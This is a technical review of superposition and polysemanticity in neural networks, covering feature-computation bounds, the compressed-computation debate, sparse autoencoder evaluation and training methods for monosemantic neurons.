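Computing many features can require a much wider layer than storing them. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved this in 2024 for certain families of tasks with on/off features. In one family, each task is an ordered list of N pairs of inputs, and the network must output, for each pair, whether both inputs are active. The same architecture must be able to perform every task in the family, with its parameters determining which one.

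The main idea is to count the tasks. N different pairs can appear in N! different orders, and each order is a different function that needs its own parameter settings. The parameters must therefore contain at least log₂(N!) bits, which is roughly N log₂ N. A network with a fixed number of m-by-m layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter has on the order of m² bits, so its width m must be at least proportional to √(N log N). Adler and Shavit prove that a bound of the same order holds even if the network may make errors on a fixed fraction, below half, of the inputs that activate exactly one listed pair.

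Storing the N outputs takes a width proportional only to log N, if the number active at once stays below a fixed limit. Going from a thousand outputs to a million doubles log N but multiplies √(N log N), the bound for computing them, by about 45. Networks can still compute more features than they have neurons, since the bound allows N to grow almost as fast as the square of the number of neurons. Shi and colleagues report that Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit when at most two inputs are active.

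The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in the family. A network built for one function can be much narrower. Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes, for every pair of n inputs, whether both are active. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it responds only if at least two of them are active. The decoder reads a pair by averaging the neurons connected to both inputs. For a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error, the width grows only as the eighth power of log n when each input has its own dimension. For a million inputs, however, (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion, so the result has little bearing on layers of realistic size.

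Neither construction shows that training would produce such a solution. Hänni and colleagues also showed that a linear map can read all these pairs from suitable random layers. A successful probe for a computed feature is therefore weak evidence that a network learned to compute that feature or uses it.

### The dispute over compressed computation

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. It had 50 ReLU neurons and 100 sparse input features, and for each feature x it had to output x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix placed the features in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, which carried the x term past the neurons, so the neurons only had to supply the 100 ReLU functions.

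The obvious solution is to compute 50 of these functions perfectly and ignore the rest. When active, a feature is uniform between −1 and 1, so ignoring its ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6. Half of the 100 features are ignored, so the average over all of them is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss, which suggested that its neurons were computing in superposition. Braun and colleagues called the phenomenon "compressed computation" because they suspected that it might differ subtly from superposition, which depends on sparsity. They thought their network's solution might depend on sparsity less than expected.

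Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random matrix. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly orthogonal, so the residual stream returned each feature with small amounts of the others mixed in. They showed that training this network is equivalent to training a plain network with one hidden layer on the target

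ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M describes the unwanted mixing. The neurons could reduce the loss by correcting the mixing, without computing all 100 ReLU functions accurately.

They tested this by changing M. With M set to zero and sparse inputs, the trained network did no better than one that computes 50 functions and ignores the others. A network trained with mixing lost its advantage immediately when they continued its training without mixing, so the mixing was not merely helping training find a better solution. Increasing M increased the advantage up to a point. The neurons read and wrote mostly along the 50 or so directions in which M was strongest.

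This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation, though Shi and colleagues note that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars. The mechanism is also not fully clear. Bhagat and colleagues built weights from M alone that beat the 50-function solution but did not match the trained network's loss.

The case in favour comes from a modified experiment in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), which shares an author, Heimersheim, with both earlier papers. The experiment removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing. With squared error, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the other half. The experiment then switched to the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. Two errors of 0.7 have almost the same total squared error as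 a single error of 1, but only about half the total fourth-power error. The new loss is therefore lower for moderate errors on every feature than for large errors on half of them.

The network now handled all 100 features about equally well. The 50-function solution had about 28 times the network's loss, measured by the fourth power of the error. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, produced the same even spread of errors.

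Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network did this. Each feature activates its own combination of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron is shared by 10 to 12 features. The output weights map each combination back to its feature. To check this, they moved the activation values produced by one feature onto the neurons of a second, and the strongest output was the second feature in every pair they tested. They also replaced the trained weights with a simple scheme that kept only the neuron combinations and three adjustable numbers, and the loss rose by just 13%.

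The two results are compatible because they concern different networks. The original network's low loss came from the mixing. The modified network appears to compute in superposition, but its outputs average only about 81% of the correct values. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain that shrinking the outputs reduces the interference that an active feature causes in the many inactive ones.

This interference may also explain why squared error was enough for the absolute-value model but not here. The absolute-value model had a ReLU at its output, which could remove negative interference. The compressed-computation network has a linear output, so even a single active feature causes errors in the outputs of other features that share its neurons. Sparsity doesn't make these errors rare compared with the errors from ignoring a feature, because both occur even when only one feature is active.

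## Evidence for the three drivers in trained networks

Researchers could make the phase diagrams because they set the frequency and importance of every feature. In a trained language model, the features are unknown, and so are their frequencies and importance. A convincing test of the three drivers would change one of them, hold the other two fixed and count the features the layer represents. The counting method would also have to be equally accurate before and after the change. The main studies meet only some of these conditions.

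### The argument from rare features

Elhage and colleagues (2022) based their case for superposition in language models on properties of language data. They reasoned that language has an enormous number of features a model could use, and that most of them, such as references to a particular famous person, rarely occur. The loss from interference should then be small compared with the benefit of representing many more features. They therefore suggested that real networks roughly imitate much larger ones in which each feature has its own neuron.

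This argument didn't include a measurement of how many features language has or how often they occur. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, partly measured this for tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write. They counted a million tokens for each combination of four text collections and four ways of splitting text into tokens. A token's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that followed this rule exactly, the 10,000th most common token would appear about once in every 114,000 tokens, and 40,000 tokens would be even rarer.

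However, a model doesn't necessarily represent the features that are rare in its data. Dropping a rare feature adds little to the loss, and toy models with unequal frequencies tended to represent the frequent features first. The argument gives reason to expect superposition in language models, but it can't be used to predict how many features they represent.

### Loss and width in language models

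Liu and colleagues tested whether superposition affects performance. They began with the ReLU autoencoder, using up to 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. On average, one feature was active per input, and some features appeared much more often than others.

Liu and colleagues varied the amount of superposition by changing the training rule while keeping the data the same. With enough ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, the model represented only about m features. When they replaced weight decay with a term that pushed the length of every feature direction towards 1, the model represented all the features. They counted a feature as represented if its direction was longer than 1/2, a natural cut-off because most lengths were close to either 0 or 1.

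A training setting could therefore switch the model between little superposition and a lot, with sparsity, importance and width unchanged. At the same width, models with more superposition had a lower loss. The three drivers affect which arrangement reconstructs the features best, but they don't guarantee that training will reach it. The experiment imposes superposition and measures the consequences, so it doesn't test what causes superposition.

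Those consequences differ between the two regimes. With little superposition, the loss comes from the dropped features. Active features have values between 0 and 2, with an average square of 4/3, so if the model represents the m most frequent features perfectly, the loss is

L = (4/3) Σᵢ>ₘ pᵢ.

Suppose the frequencies follow a power law, with pᵢ proportional to i^(−α) and α above 1. If there are far more features than dimensions, this sum is proportional to m^(−(α−1)), where m is the width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

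With strong superposition, the model represents every feature and the loss comes from interference. Squared overlaps between feature vectors shrink roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, so doubling the width should roughly halve the loss. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss of trained models as 1/m^a and found exponents close to the predicted 1 for three very different frequency distributions. The exponent was 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly. In further tests, making more features active at once increased the loss roughly in proportion but left the exponent almost unchanged.

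The exponent did change when frequencies were very unequal. For α above about 1.5, it was close to 2(α − 1), a rule that Liu and colleagues found by fitting the results but could not derive. They suggest that only about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps small, so the rarest features are crowded together.

They then studied four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and used its row in the output head as the feature's direction. The output head is the matrix that converts the model's last activation vector into a score for each token. All the rows had nonzero lengths, although the vocabularies were many times larger than the models' widths. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width, with considerable scatter.

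To test the prediction about loss, Liu and colleagues fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀

to the models' losses on four text datasets. The constant L₀ covers whatever loss doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language, and the fit allowed a different value for each combination of model family and dataset. C and a were the same for all of them. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. A separate estimate, from published results on DeepMind's Chinchilla models, gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

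Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, but they don't establish that overlapping directions cause the loss. Wider models in these families usually also have more layers, and the transformer layers add their own losses. Liu and colleagues have to assume that those losses fall at a similar rate. They also discuss an earlier theory that predicts the same 1/m decline because many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, which average out as the network gets wider. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with capacity to spare, but the exponent alone can't rule it out.

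The overlap measurements are even weaker evidence, because an untrained output head would pass the same test. If 50,000 nonzero vectors share a space of a few thousand dimensions, many of them must overlap, and random vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions.

Shi and colleagues add that the analysis covers only the output head, so it does not show what happens in earlier layers. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics.

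Nobody trains language models with the special term that produced strong superposition in the toy model. Liu and colleagues did not study why language models would still have strong superposition, but they offer two possible reasons. Their usual training loss may favour giving every token a nonzero direction. Width may also help, because m²/2, where m is the width, exceeds the vocabulary size in these models. At a width of 512, for example, m²/2 is about 131,000.

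### Estimating the number of features inside a layer

The measure from *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate superposition in layers whose features are unknown. If direction i of the sparse autoencoder has a share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

and the compression ratio is F divided by the number of neurons. Two directions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 count as only 1.38 effective features.

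Because of this weighting, the ratio can miss much of the superposition in a layer. Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons represents 10,000 features whose shares are inversely proportional to their rank. F is then about 740, which gives a ratio of 0.74, although the layer represents ten features per neuron. The argument from rare features is about the features that F discounts most. A ratio above 1 is easier to interpret. F can't exceed the number of directions in use, so the sparse autoencoder must have used more directions than the layer has neurons, though the network may not have used the same ones.

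The paper tested the measure on 100 toy models with 20 features, 5 dimensions and widely varying sparsity. Applying the measure directly to the weights gave a reference value for each model. The values obtained from a sparse autoencoder, given only the activations, had a correlation of 0.94 with these reference values. At least in these models, the method can detect changes in superposition without access to the true features.

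The count also depends on the settings of the sparse autoencoder. In the paper's tests on small networks trained on a parity task, the count levelled off as the set of directions grew, provided the penalty on activation was strong enough. With a weak penalty it kept growing, apparently because the autoencoder split single features into several. The paper therefore recommends comparing networks under identical settings and not reading F as a literal count.

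It then applied the measure to several kinds of trained network, in experiments that it describes as preliminary. One experiment, which bears on sparsity, forced the activations of small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences into fewer and fewer dimensions. For reversal, the compression ratio rose from about 0.3 to 1. Narrowing the layer further didn't push the ratio above 1, and performance eventually collapsed. The sorting networks behaved similarly. The paper attributes this to the tasks using most of their features on most inputs, so that sharing dimensions would cause constant interference. This fits the toy models, in which dense features rarely share dimensions. But the experiment didn't vary sparsity within a task, so other properties of reversing and sorting could explain the result.

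Two other experiments varied width together with a training method. The first used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half, and narrow networks lost more than wide ones, possibly because a network has to spread each feature over several neurons to protect it from dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. Dropout can therefore make neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition.

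The second experiment trained image classifiers on adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. The effect on superposition depended on the network's width and the difficulty of the task. One might have expected a reduction, because Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs. Networks with a single layer of 8 neurons lost effective features, while those with 512 gained them, even when they had to distinguish ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, the training had almost no effect at a quarter of the standard width and greatly increased the number of effective features at double the standard width.

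These results suggest that limited width forces a network to represent fewer features. However, they compare each network with the same network before adversarial training, so they don't test the toy models' prediction about how the number of features per neuron changes with width alone.

The paper also reports on a network that learned addition modulo 53. The network first memorised its training examples and later suddenly began to solve new ones. The effective number of features dropped sharply at that point, perhaps because a general rule needs fewer features than a table of memorised answers. The three drivers do not account for this kind of change, because width and data stayed the same throughout.

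The only language model in the study was Pythia-70M, a small model with about 500 dimensions. For one early layer, the text reports 5,600 effective features, while a figure caption gives 10,000. Even the lower number would mean about 11 features per dimension. The reliability of these estimates depends on how well sparse autoencoders find the features that a network uses.

### Sparse autoencoders with random directions

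Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give reason for doubt. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each direction is, and a decoder, which adds the active directions together. In one set of controls, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

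If the usual tests measured whether a sparse autoencoder had found the network's features, the fully trained autoencoders should have done far better than the controls. The table shows results for one common type of sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Test | Fully trained | Directions held near random | Directions fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
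| Accuracy in detecting a concept from one direction | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Score for editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

In the concept test, guessing would score 0.5. The editing test might, for example, try to make the model name Japan as the country Paris is in while still naming French as the language Parisians speak. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe what activates each direction, then tested whether the descriptions predicted the direction's activity on other passages. Accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for directions held near random.

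The controls are only partly random. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost orthogonal to any given feature, but a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to that feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The directions held near random could therefore move substantially toward real features during training. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the maximum similarity to the feature to about 0.31, but the concept and editing scores remained fairly high, at 0.64 and 0.68. The encoder was also trained in both controls, so it could detect real features even when the decoder's directions were meaningless.

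Another experiment avoids these complications by using synthetic activations with known features. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder. When feature frequencies varied widely, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

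This test is demanding because the layer had few spare dimensions. By the basis pursuit formula, k log(n/k), recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 100 dimensions, even before constant factors. Recovery was still possible, since one type of sparse autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features when all of them were equally frequent. On Gemma-2-2B, the same type had no clear advantage over its random controls.

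A sparse autoencoder can spread its activity over thousands of directions and explain most of the variance without having found the network's features. The entropy formula in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* would still produce a large effective number of features in that case. Korznikov and colleagues also cite Heap and colleagues (2025), whose sparse autoencoders found features even in untrained transformers with random weights. A useful check would be to calculate F with random directions and compare it with the published values.

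One reply is that Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and that full training did help. The fully trained versions explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they were significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 and at editing facts in 20. Another reply, from *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, is that two networks measured with identical settings can still be compared even if absolute counts are unreliable.

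The second reply works best when the networks have the same width and process the same data, as in the experiments on dropout and modular addition. Those comparisons are still tentative evidence that training changes how many features a network uses. The reply works less well for comparisons that test the drivers themselves. If one network's features are rarer than another's, a sparse autoencoder will probably miss more of them, so the count can fall even when both networks represent equally many. Comparing networks of different widths is also difficult, because researchers usually scale the number of autoencoder directions with the number of neurons. The adversarial experiments used four directions per neuron, so the compression ratio could never exceed 4.

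The figure of 11 or 20 features per dimension in Pythia-70M is therefore not a reliable count. The results of Liu and colleagues are unaffected because they used no sparse autoencoders, but those results still cover only the output head.

### Testing each driver separately

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown features by studying features they can name in advance. According to Shi and colleagues, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of width this way in vision transformers trained to sort images into ten classes. They treated the classes as the features and narrowed a layer of the network. As the layer became narrower, the pattern of adversarial attacks correlated more strongly with the interference between class directions. In a synthetic version with as many dimensions as classes, the directions became orthogonal and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. This supports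 the claim that a lack of width makes directions overlap, though only for a small number of output classes.

The evidence on sparsity is less direct, because neither Liu and colleagues nor *Superposition as Lossy Compression* varied how often a feature occurs in a language model's training data. The closest substitute is an autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained on real text, which represented thousands of words in 800 dimensions and depended on the ReLU for the rarer ones. Although the word frequencies were real, the network was trained only to reconstruct its input.

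Importance is the hardest driver to test. The toy models predict that a network will drop rare and unimportant features first. But if a sparse autoencoder missed rare features, the network would appear to have dropped them even if it had kept them all. A feature's importance is also difficult to measure without first identifying it.

A more direct experiment could add invented names to a language model's training text. Researchers could vary how often each name appears and how much it helps predict the words that follow, train models of several widths, and test whether a decoder can recover each name from the activations. They would have to keep other training choices the same, including weight decay, dropout and any activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret, because these can also change how features share dimensions.

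## Experiments on making neurons monosemantic

A neuron may carry several features because the layer has too few dimensions, because orthogonal features are rotated away from the neuron axes, or because of an accident of training. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that two features can end up on one neuron even when the layer has enough neurons for every feature, which they call incidental polysemanticity. If the mixing isn't needed for a low loss, a change in training might remove it without hurting performance.

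### Two features on one neuron by chance

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report of this work, describes the model. It is a ReLU autoencoder without biases, with n features and at least as many neurons, m. Each training input contains exactly one active feature, with a value of 1. Training also penalises the sum of the absolute values of the activations, a method known as L1 regularisation. When feature i is active, the activation vector is simply wᵢ, so the loss is

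L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁],

where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of wᵢ, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

One good solution gives every feature its own neuron. Another puts two features on the same neuron with opposite signs, as an antipodal pair. The two features are never active together, so the pair causes no errors. Its penalty is also the same as for two separate neurons, so the loss does not favor separate neurons.

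The random starting weights decide which solution training reaches. The term that draws each direction towards length 1 increases a weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all weights at the same rate. Up to a constant, weights above

λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)

grow and weights below it shrink to zero. As the direction approaches length 1, the threshold rises. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.1 when the squared length is 0.9, and 0.5 when the squared length is 0.98. Larger and larger weights disappear until only one is left, usually the one that happened to be largest at the start.

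Two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. In half of these cases, the weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and at least one of them loses its place on that neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite and both features stay. Since there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

n²/(4m).

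The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096, and the trained models matched these predictions fairly closely. In the layer of 256, having 64 polysemantic neurons would leave another 64 without any feature. Adding neurons is an inefficient way to reduce polysemanticity, because the predicted number of polysemantic neurons doesn't fall to one until the layer has about 16,000 neurons.

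In a comment on the report, a reader objected that the result probably depends on features never being active together. If features were independent, those on the same neuron would sometimes cancel, and training would be pushed to separate them. The reader expected much less polysemanticity in that case, and perhaps none. The researchers agreed that the assumption mattered but considered it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely occur together. The incentive to separate rare features would be weak, because for on/off features that are each active with probability 0.001, sharing a neuron adds only about 0.000002 to the expected squared error.

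Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as L1 regularisation. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests a repair that leaves the rest of the network alone. It involves duplicating a neuron that carries two features, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training, in the hope that each copy will specialise in one of the features.

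### Equal loss with different neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) studied how much training choices can change the number of monosemantic neurons. In their set-up, a fixed random matrix compresses 512 features into 64 input dimensions, so the features already overlap when they reach the network. The network has a hidden layer of ReLU neurons with biases, followed by a linear output layer. The number of neurons can vary without changing the number of features or input dimensions. In most experiments, each feature was active with probability 1/64, so eight were active per input on average, and active values were uniform between 0 and 1.

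They trained such networks on three tasks:

- The feature decoder had to recover the values of all 512 features.
- The re-projector had to output a different random compression of the features, again with 64 dimensions.
- The absolute-value network received the compressed difference between two feature vectors and had to output the absolute value of that difference for every feature.

To measure monosemanticity, Jermyn and colleagues activated each feature alone, at a value of 1. They divided a neuron's highest activation by the sum of its activations over all features, and called the neuron monosemantic if the result was above 0.999. This threshold is strict, since a neuron with an activation of 1 for one feature and 0.01 for another scores 0.990 and fails. But because the test uses one feature at a time, a neuron can pass even if a combination of other features would activate it.

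In feature decoders with 1,024 neurons, higher learning rates produced many more monosemantic neurons but essentially the same loss. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and 5 had two. The remaining 4 had neurons with scores between 0.9 and 0.999.

At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. Jermyn and colleagues tried several analyses but couldn't work out how these networks decoded the input. They tentatively concluded that the different solutions were separate minima of the loss. If a path of equal loss connected them, one would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss levelled off.

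The results were similar when feature frequencies followed a power law, but the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably. The rarest features were probably still gaining their own neurons, with little effect on the average loss.

### Starting with negative biases

In these networks, monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and polysemantic ones had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting every neuron with a bias of about −1. At the start of training, the magnitude of a neuron's weighted input was typically about √p, or 0.125, so this bias switched all the neurons off.

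Neurons that are always off have no gradient, so training can't change their weights. The researchers therefore applied weight decay to the biases alone, which moved them slowly towards zero until neurons began to activate. They turned the decay off for the second half of training, so the final network was still a minimum of the ordinary loss.

With this method, feature decoders had many monosemantic neurons at every learning rate, and their loss was as low as before or slightly lower. For ReLU neurons, the exact starting bias hardly mattered as long as it was below about −√p. The method also worked with power-law frequencies and with GELU neurons, but the GELU networks needed a starting bias close to −1. The re-projector again had roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature, even though its task never requires it to output individual features.

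The absolute-value task was harder. Networks with 2,048 neurons no longer reached equal losses, and the loss was lower in those with more monosemantic neurons. Several networks that started with a negative bias still became largely polysemantic. Preventing this also required a high learning rate or slower decay of the biases. Jermyn and colleagues think this is because the task takes longer to learn, so the biases can pass through the useful range before features have settled on neurons. They describe the method as fragile for this reason and suggest replacing it with a penalty that keeps pulling the biases towards a negative value.

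### What the neurons compute

A negative bias suits a neuron that has to distinguish one feature from interference. If the features have random directions of length 1 in 64 dimensions, eight active features typically cause interference of about

√(8 × 1/64 × 1/3) ≈ 0.2

in the reading of another. A small reading is therefore usually interference, and the best output is close to zero.

The trained networks followed this pattern. When a feature had one monosemantic neuron, that neuron contributed nothing until the feature's value reached about 0.4. Its contribution then rose linearly but stayed below the true value, because there was always some chance that the feature was absent. A single ReLU neuron can bend the output only once. A second neuron for the same feature was still useful because it let the output bend again at about 0.8 and follow the true value closely from there.

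When features were four times rarer, the output bent at lower values, about 0.3 and 0.6. This fits the explanation, because the typical interference also falls by half.

Every feature decoder in the main test of negative starting biases also had 65 neurons with positive biases, which responded to a large share of the features. The number of these neurons stayed close to the number of input dimensions, with 33 for 32 dimensions and 130 for 128.

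These neurons are hard to interpret individually, but together they compute an almost linear map from the features to the outputs, because their positive biases keep them mostly above zero, where the ReLU has no effect. The map's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its main directions, are all close to 0 or 1, so the map is close to a projection. At most 64 of them can be nonzero because all the information passes through 64 input dimensions. This limit explains why many more of these neurons would not be useful, but not why their number is always slightly above the number of dimensions.

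The diagonal entries of a rank-64 projection add up to 64, an average of 0.125 across 512 features, so the group should add about an eighth of each feature's value to its output. Jermyn and colleagues measured slopes between 0.09 and 0.16. This small contribution improves the output at low values, where the monosemantic neurons give zero but the best estimate is slightly higher. A network can therefore give every feature its own neuron and still benefit from some polysemantic ones.

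### Sparse features and the location of the bottleneck

Making features rarer can have opposite effects on neurons, depending on where the network is narrow. Elhage and colleagues trained a version of their autoencoder with ten features and five hidden ReLU neurons. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 models and examined the one with the lowest loss. As features became rarer, the neurons in these models went from monosemantic to polysemantic, because the narrow hidden layer could then store more features.

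In the feature decoder, the input is the narrow part, and the hidden layer has room for every feature. Rarer features are easier to separate, so they favour monosemantic neurons. The number of monosemantic neurons was highest when about 16 features were active per input, a quarter of the number of input dimensions. It declined gradually as more features became active, and almost none remained at about 128, twice the number of input dimensions. The number also fell when features were very rare, but this seems to be an effect of training. Networks learned rare features slowly, and the negative biases had mostly decayed by the time they had learned them. Slower decay produced more monosemantic neurons.

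### More neurons and more computation

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons. The loss fell as they added neurons up to 512, one for each feature, and changed little after that. Adding more neurons beyond that point mostly increased the number of monosemantic neurons.

They then compared networks whose biases started negative to networks whose biases started around zero. With 16 to 128 neurons, the losses were indistinguishable. With 256, 384 or 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks had slightly higher losses, and above 512 they had slightly lower ones. The paper claims that networks can become more monosemantic without increasing the loss, even when features outnumber neurons. The comparison supports that claim for the smallest networks but not for those with 256 or 384 neurons.

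The networks with fewer neurons than features matter most for the general claim about compression, since language models probably have far more features than neurons. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively view polysemanticity as a response to having too few neurons. They consider one neuron per feature the more natural solution for this task when neurons are plentiful.

Each neuron in the feature decoder has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so doubling the number of neurons roughly doubles the number of multiplications. To reduce the computation, Jermyn and colleagues removed connections at random before training. Removing even a modest share of the connections increased the loss so much that a smaller network with all its connections performed better for the same amount of computation.

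Elhage and colleagues had proposed a different way to add neurons, the mixture-of-experts model, which groups neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks on each input. Neurons for German text, for example, needn't run on French text. If one block in ten runs at a time, the model can have roughly ten times as many neurons for a similar amount of computation.

In an ideal mixture-of-experts model, an inactive neuron would require no computation. Splitting a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones would then add computation only on inputs where its features would otherwise have interfered. Elhage and colleagues' preliminary comparisons suggested that superposition would not be the best arrangement under these conditions, though its disadvantage would shrink towards zero in the limit. Real mixture-of-experts models fall short of this ideal because they must switch whole blocks of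 neurons on or off.

### Penalties on activations

Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their autoencoder by adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, but this increased the loss. They describe the penalty as eliminating features whose importance is below some threshold, especially those that don't line up with a neuron.

A short calculation shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose an on/off feature of importance I has a neuron to itself, with weight s and no bias. Each time the feature is active, it adds

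I(1 − s²)² + λs

to the loss. Dropping it would add I. For some value of s, keeping the feature is better, provided that I is above about 0.92λ. The feature's frequency makes no difference, because it multiplies both losses equally.

Features spread over several neurons have a higher threshold. A direction of length 1 has an L1 penalty of λ if it lies along one neuron's axis, 1.41λ if it is split equally between two neurons and 2λ if it is split equally between four. L1 regularisation therefore encourages features to line up with neurons.

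The penalty doesn't directly discourage antipodal pairs, however. Two features with opposite signs on one neuron incur the same penalty as two features on separate neurons, so Lecomte and colleagues' model could keep such pairs. A ReLU on the hidden layer would rule them out, since it removes negative activations. If features outnumber neurons in a layer without that ReLU, a penalty may have to eliminate many features before each remaining feature has its own neuron.

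Performance suffers less when neurons are plentiful. In the feature decoder with 1,024 neurons, Jermyn and colleagues found that the best L1 penalty gave about as many monosemantic neurons as a negative starting bias, with a similar loss. A stronger penalty worsened performance, and a weaker one left more neurons polysemantic. L1 regularisation changes which solutions have a low loss, while the starting bias affects which solution training finds. The two methods can be combined.

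Elhage and colleagues also argued that slightly reducing superposition in any model should barely increase its loss. At the level of superposition that minimizes the loss, the slope of the loss is zero, so a small change increases the loss in proportion to the square of that change. Reducing superposition by 1% would then increase the loss about a hundredth as much as reducing it by 10%. This argument assumes that superposition can change smoothly, which is more plausible in a large network than in a model that jumps between a few arrangements.

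A sparsity penalty can also cause mixing in sparse autoencoders. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes this mixing to limiting activity (the "rate") while keeping reconstruction error (the "distortion") low. Suppose two features with orthogonal directions of length 1 are both active with a value of 1. Representing them with two separate directions takes a total activity of 2, but a single direction halfway between them takes only 1.41.

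According to the paper's theory, mixing depends on how often features occur together, whether or not they are correlated. Two independent features that are each active in 90% of inputs coincide in 81% of them, so a merged direction would often save activity. If two perfectly correlated features were active in only one input in a thousand, merging them would save activity far less often. This route to mixing differs from the one in Lecomte and colleagues' model, where the features never occurred together.

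### Adversarial training

Superposition gives an attacker more ways to change a feature's output. In an autoencoder without superposition, an attacker can change the output for feature i only by changing feature i itself. With superposition, feature directions overlap, so small changes to many other features can add up in the output for feature i.

In the ReLU autoencoder, the most effective small change for one output lies along the corresponding row of WᵀW. If wᵢ has length 1 and the ReLU is not blocking the output, a change of size δ along that row alters the output by

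δ√(Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²) = δ/√Cᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the feature's capacity. The squared error from the attack is therefore δ²/Cᵢ. For a feature in an antipodal pair, this is twice as large as for a feature with its own dimension.

Elhage and colleagues tested attacks of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension, as the formula suggests. They calculated the attacks from the weights because searching for them by gradient descent worked poorly on very sparse models, in which the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time.

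Elhage and colleagues then trained models on adversarial attacks, each aimed at a random feature. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks as large as 80% of the input's length, which is hardly a small disturbance. They called the result unsatisfying and did not pursue the method, partly because adversarial training took a lot of compute. Stronger attacks might have worked better.

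The method may also not carry over to other networks, since adversarial training had mixed effects in the later experiments on image classifiers.

### SoLU and layer normalisation

Another approach is to change the activation function. In *Softmax Linear Units*, also from 2022, Elhage and other researchers replaced the usual activation function in language models with one called SoLU. It multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's share of a softmax:

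SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

Large values keep most of their size and suppress smaller ones, so a feature that relies on one neuron has an advantage over a feature spread across several. The researchers found that some features became easier to read from individual neurons. They also found evidence that other features remained in the layer at small magnitudes, and that layer normalisation restored them by subtracting the average activation and rescaling the result to a standard size.

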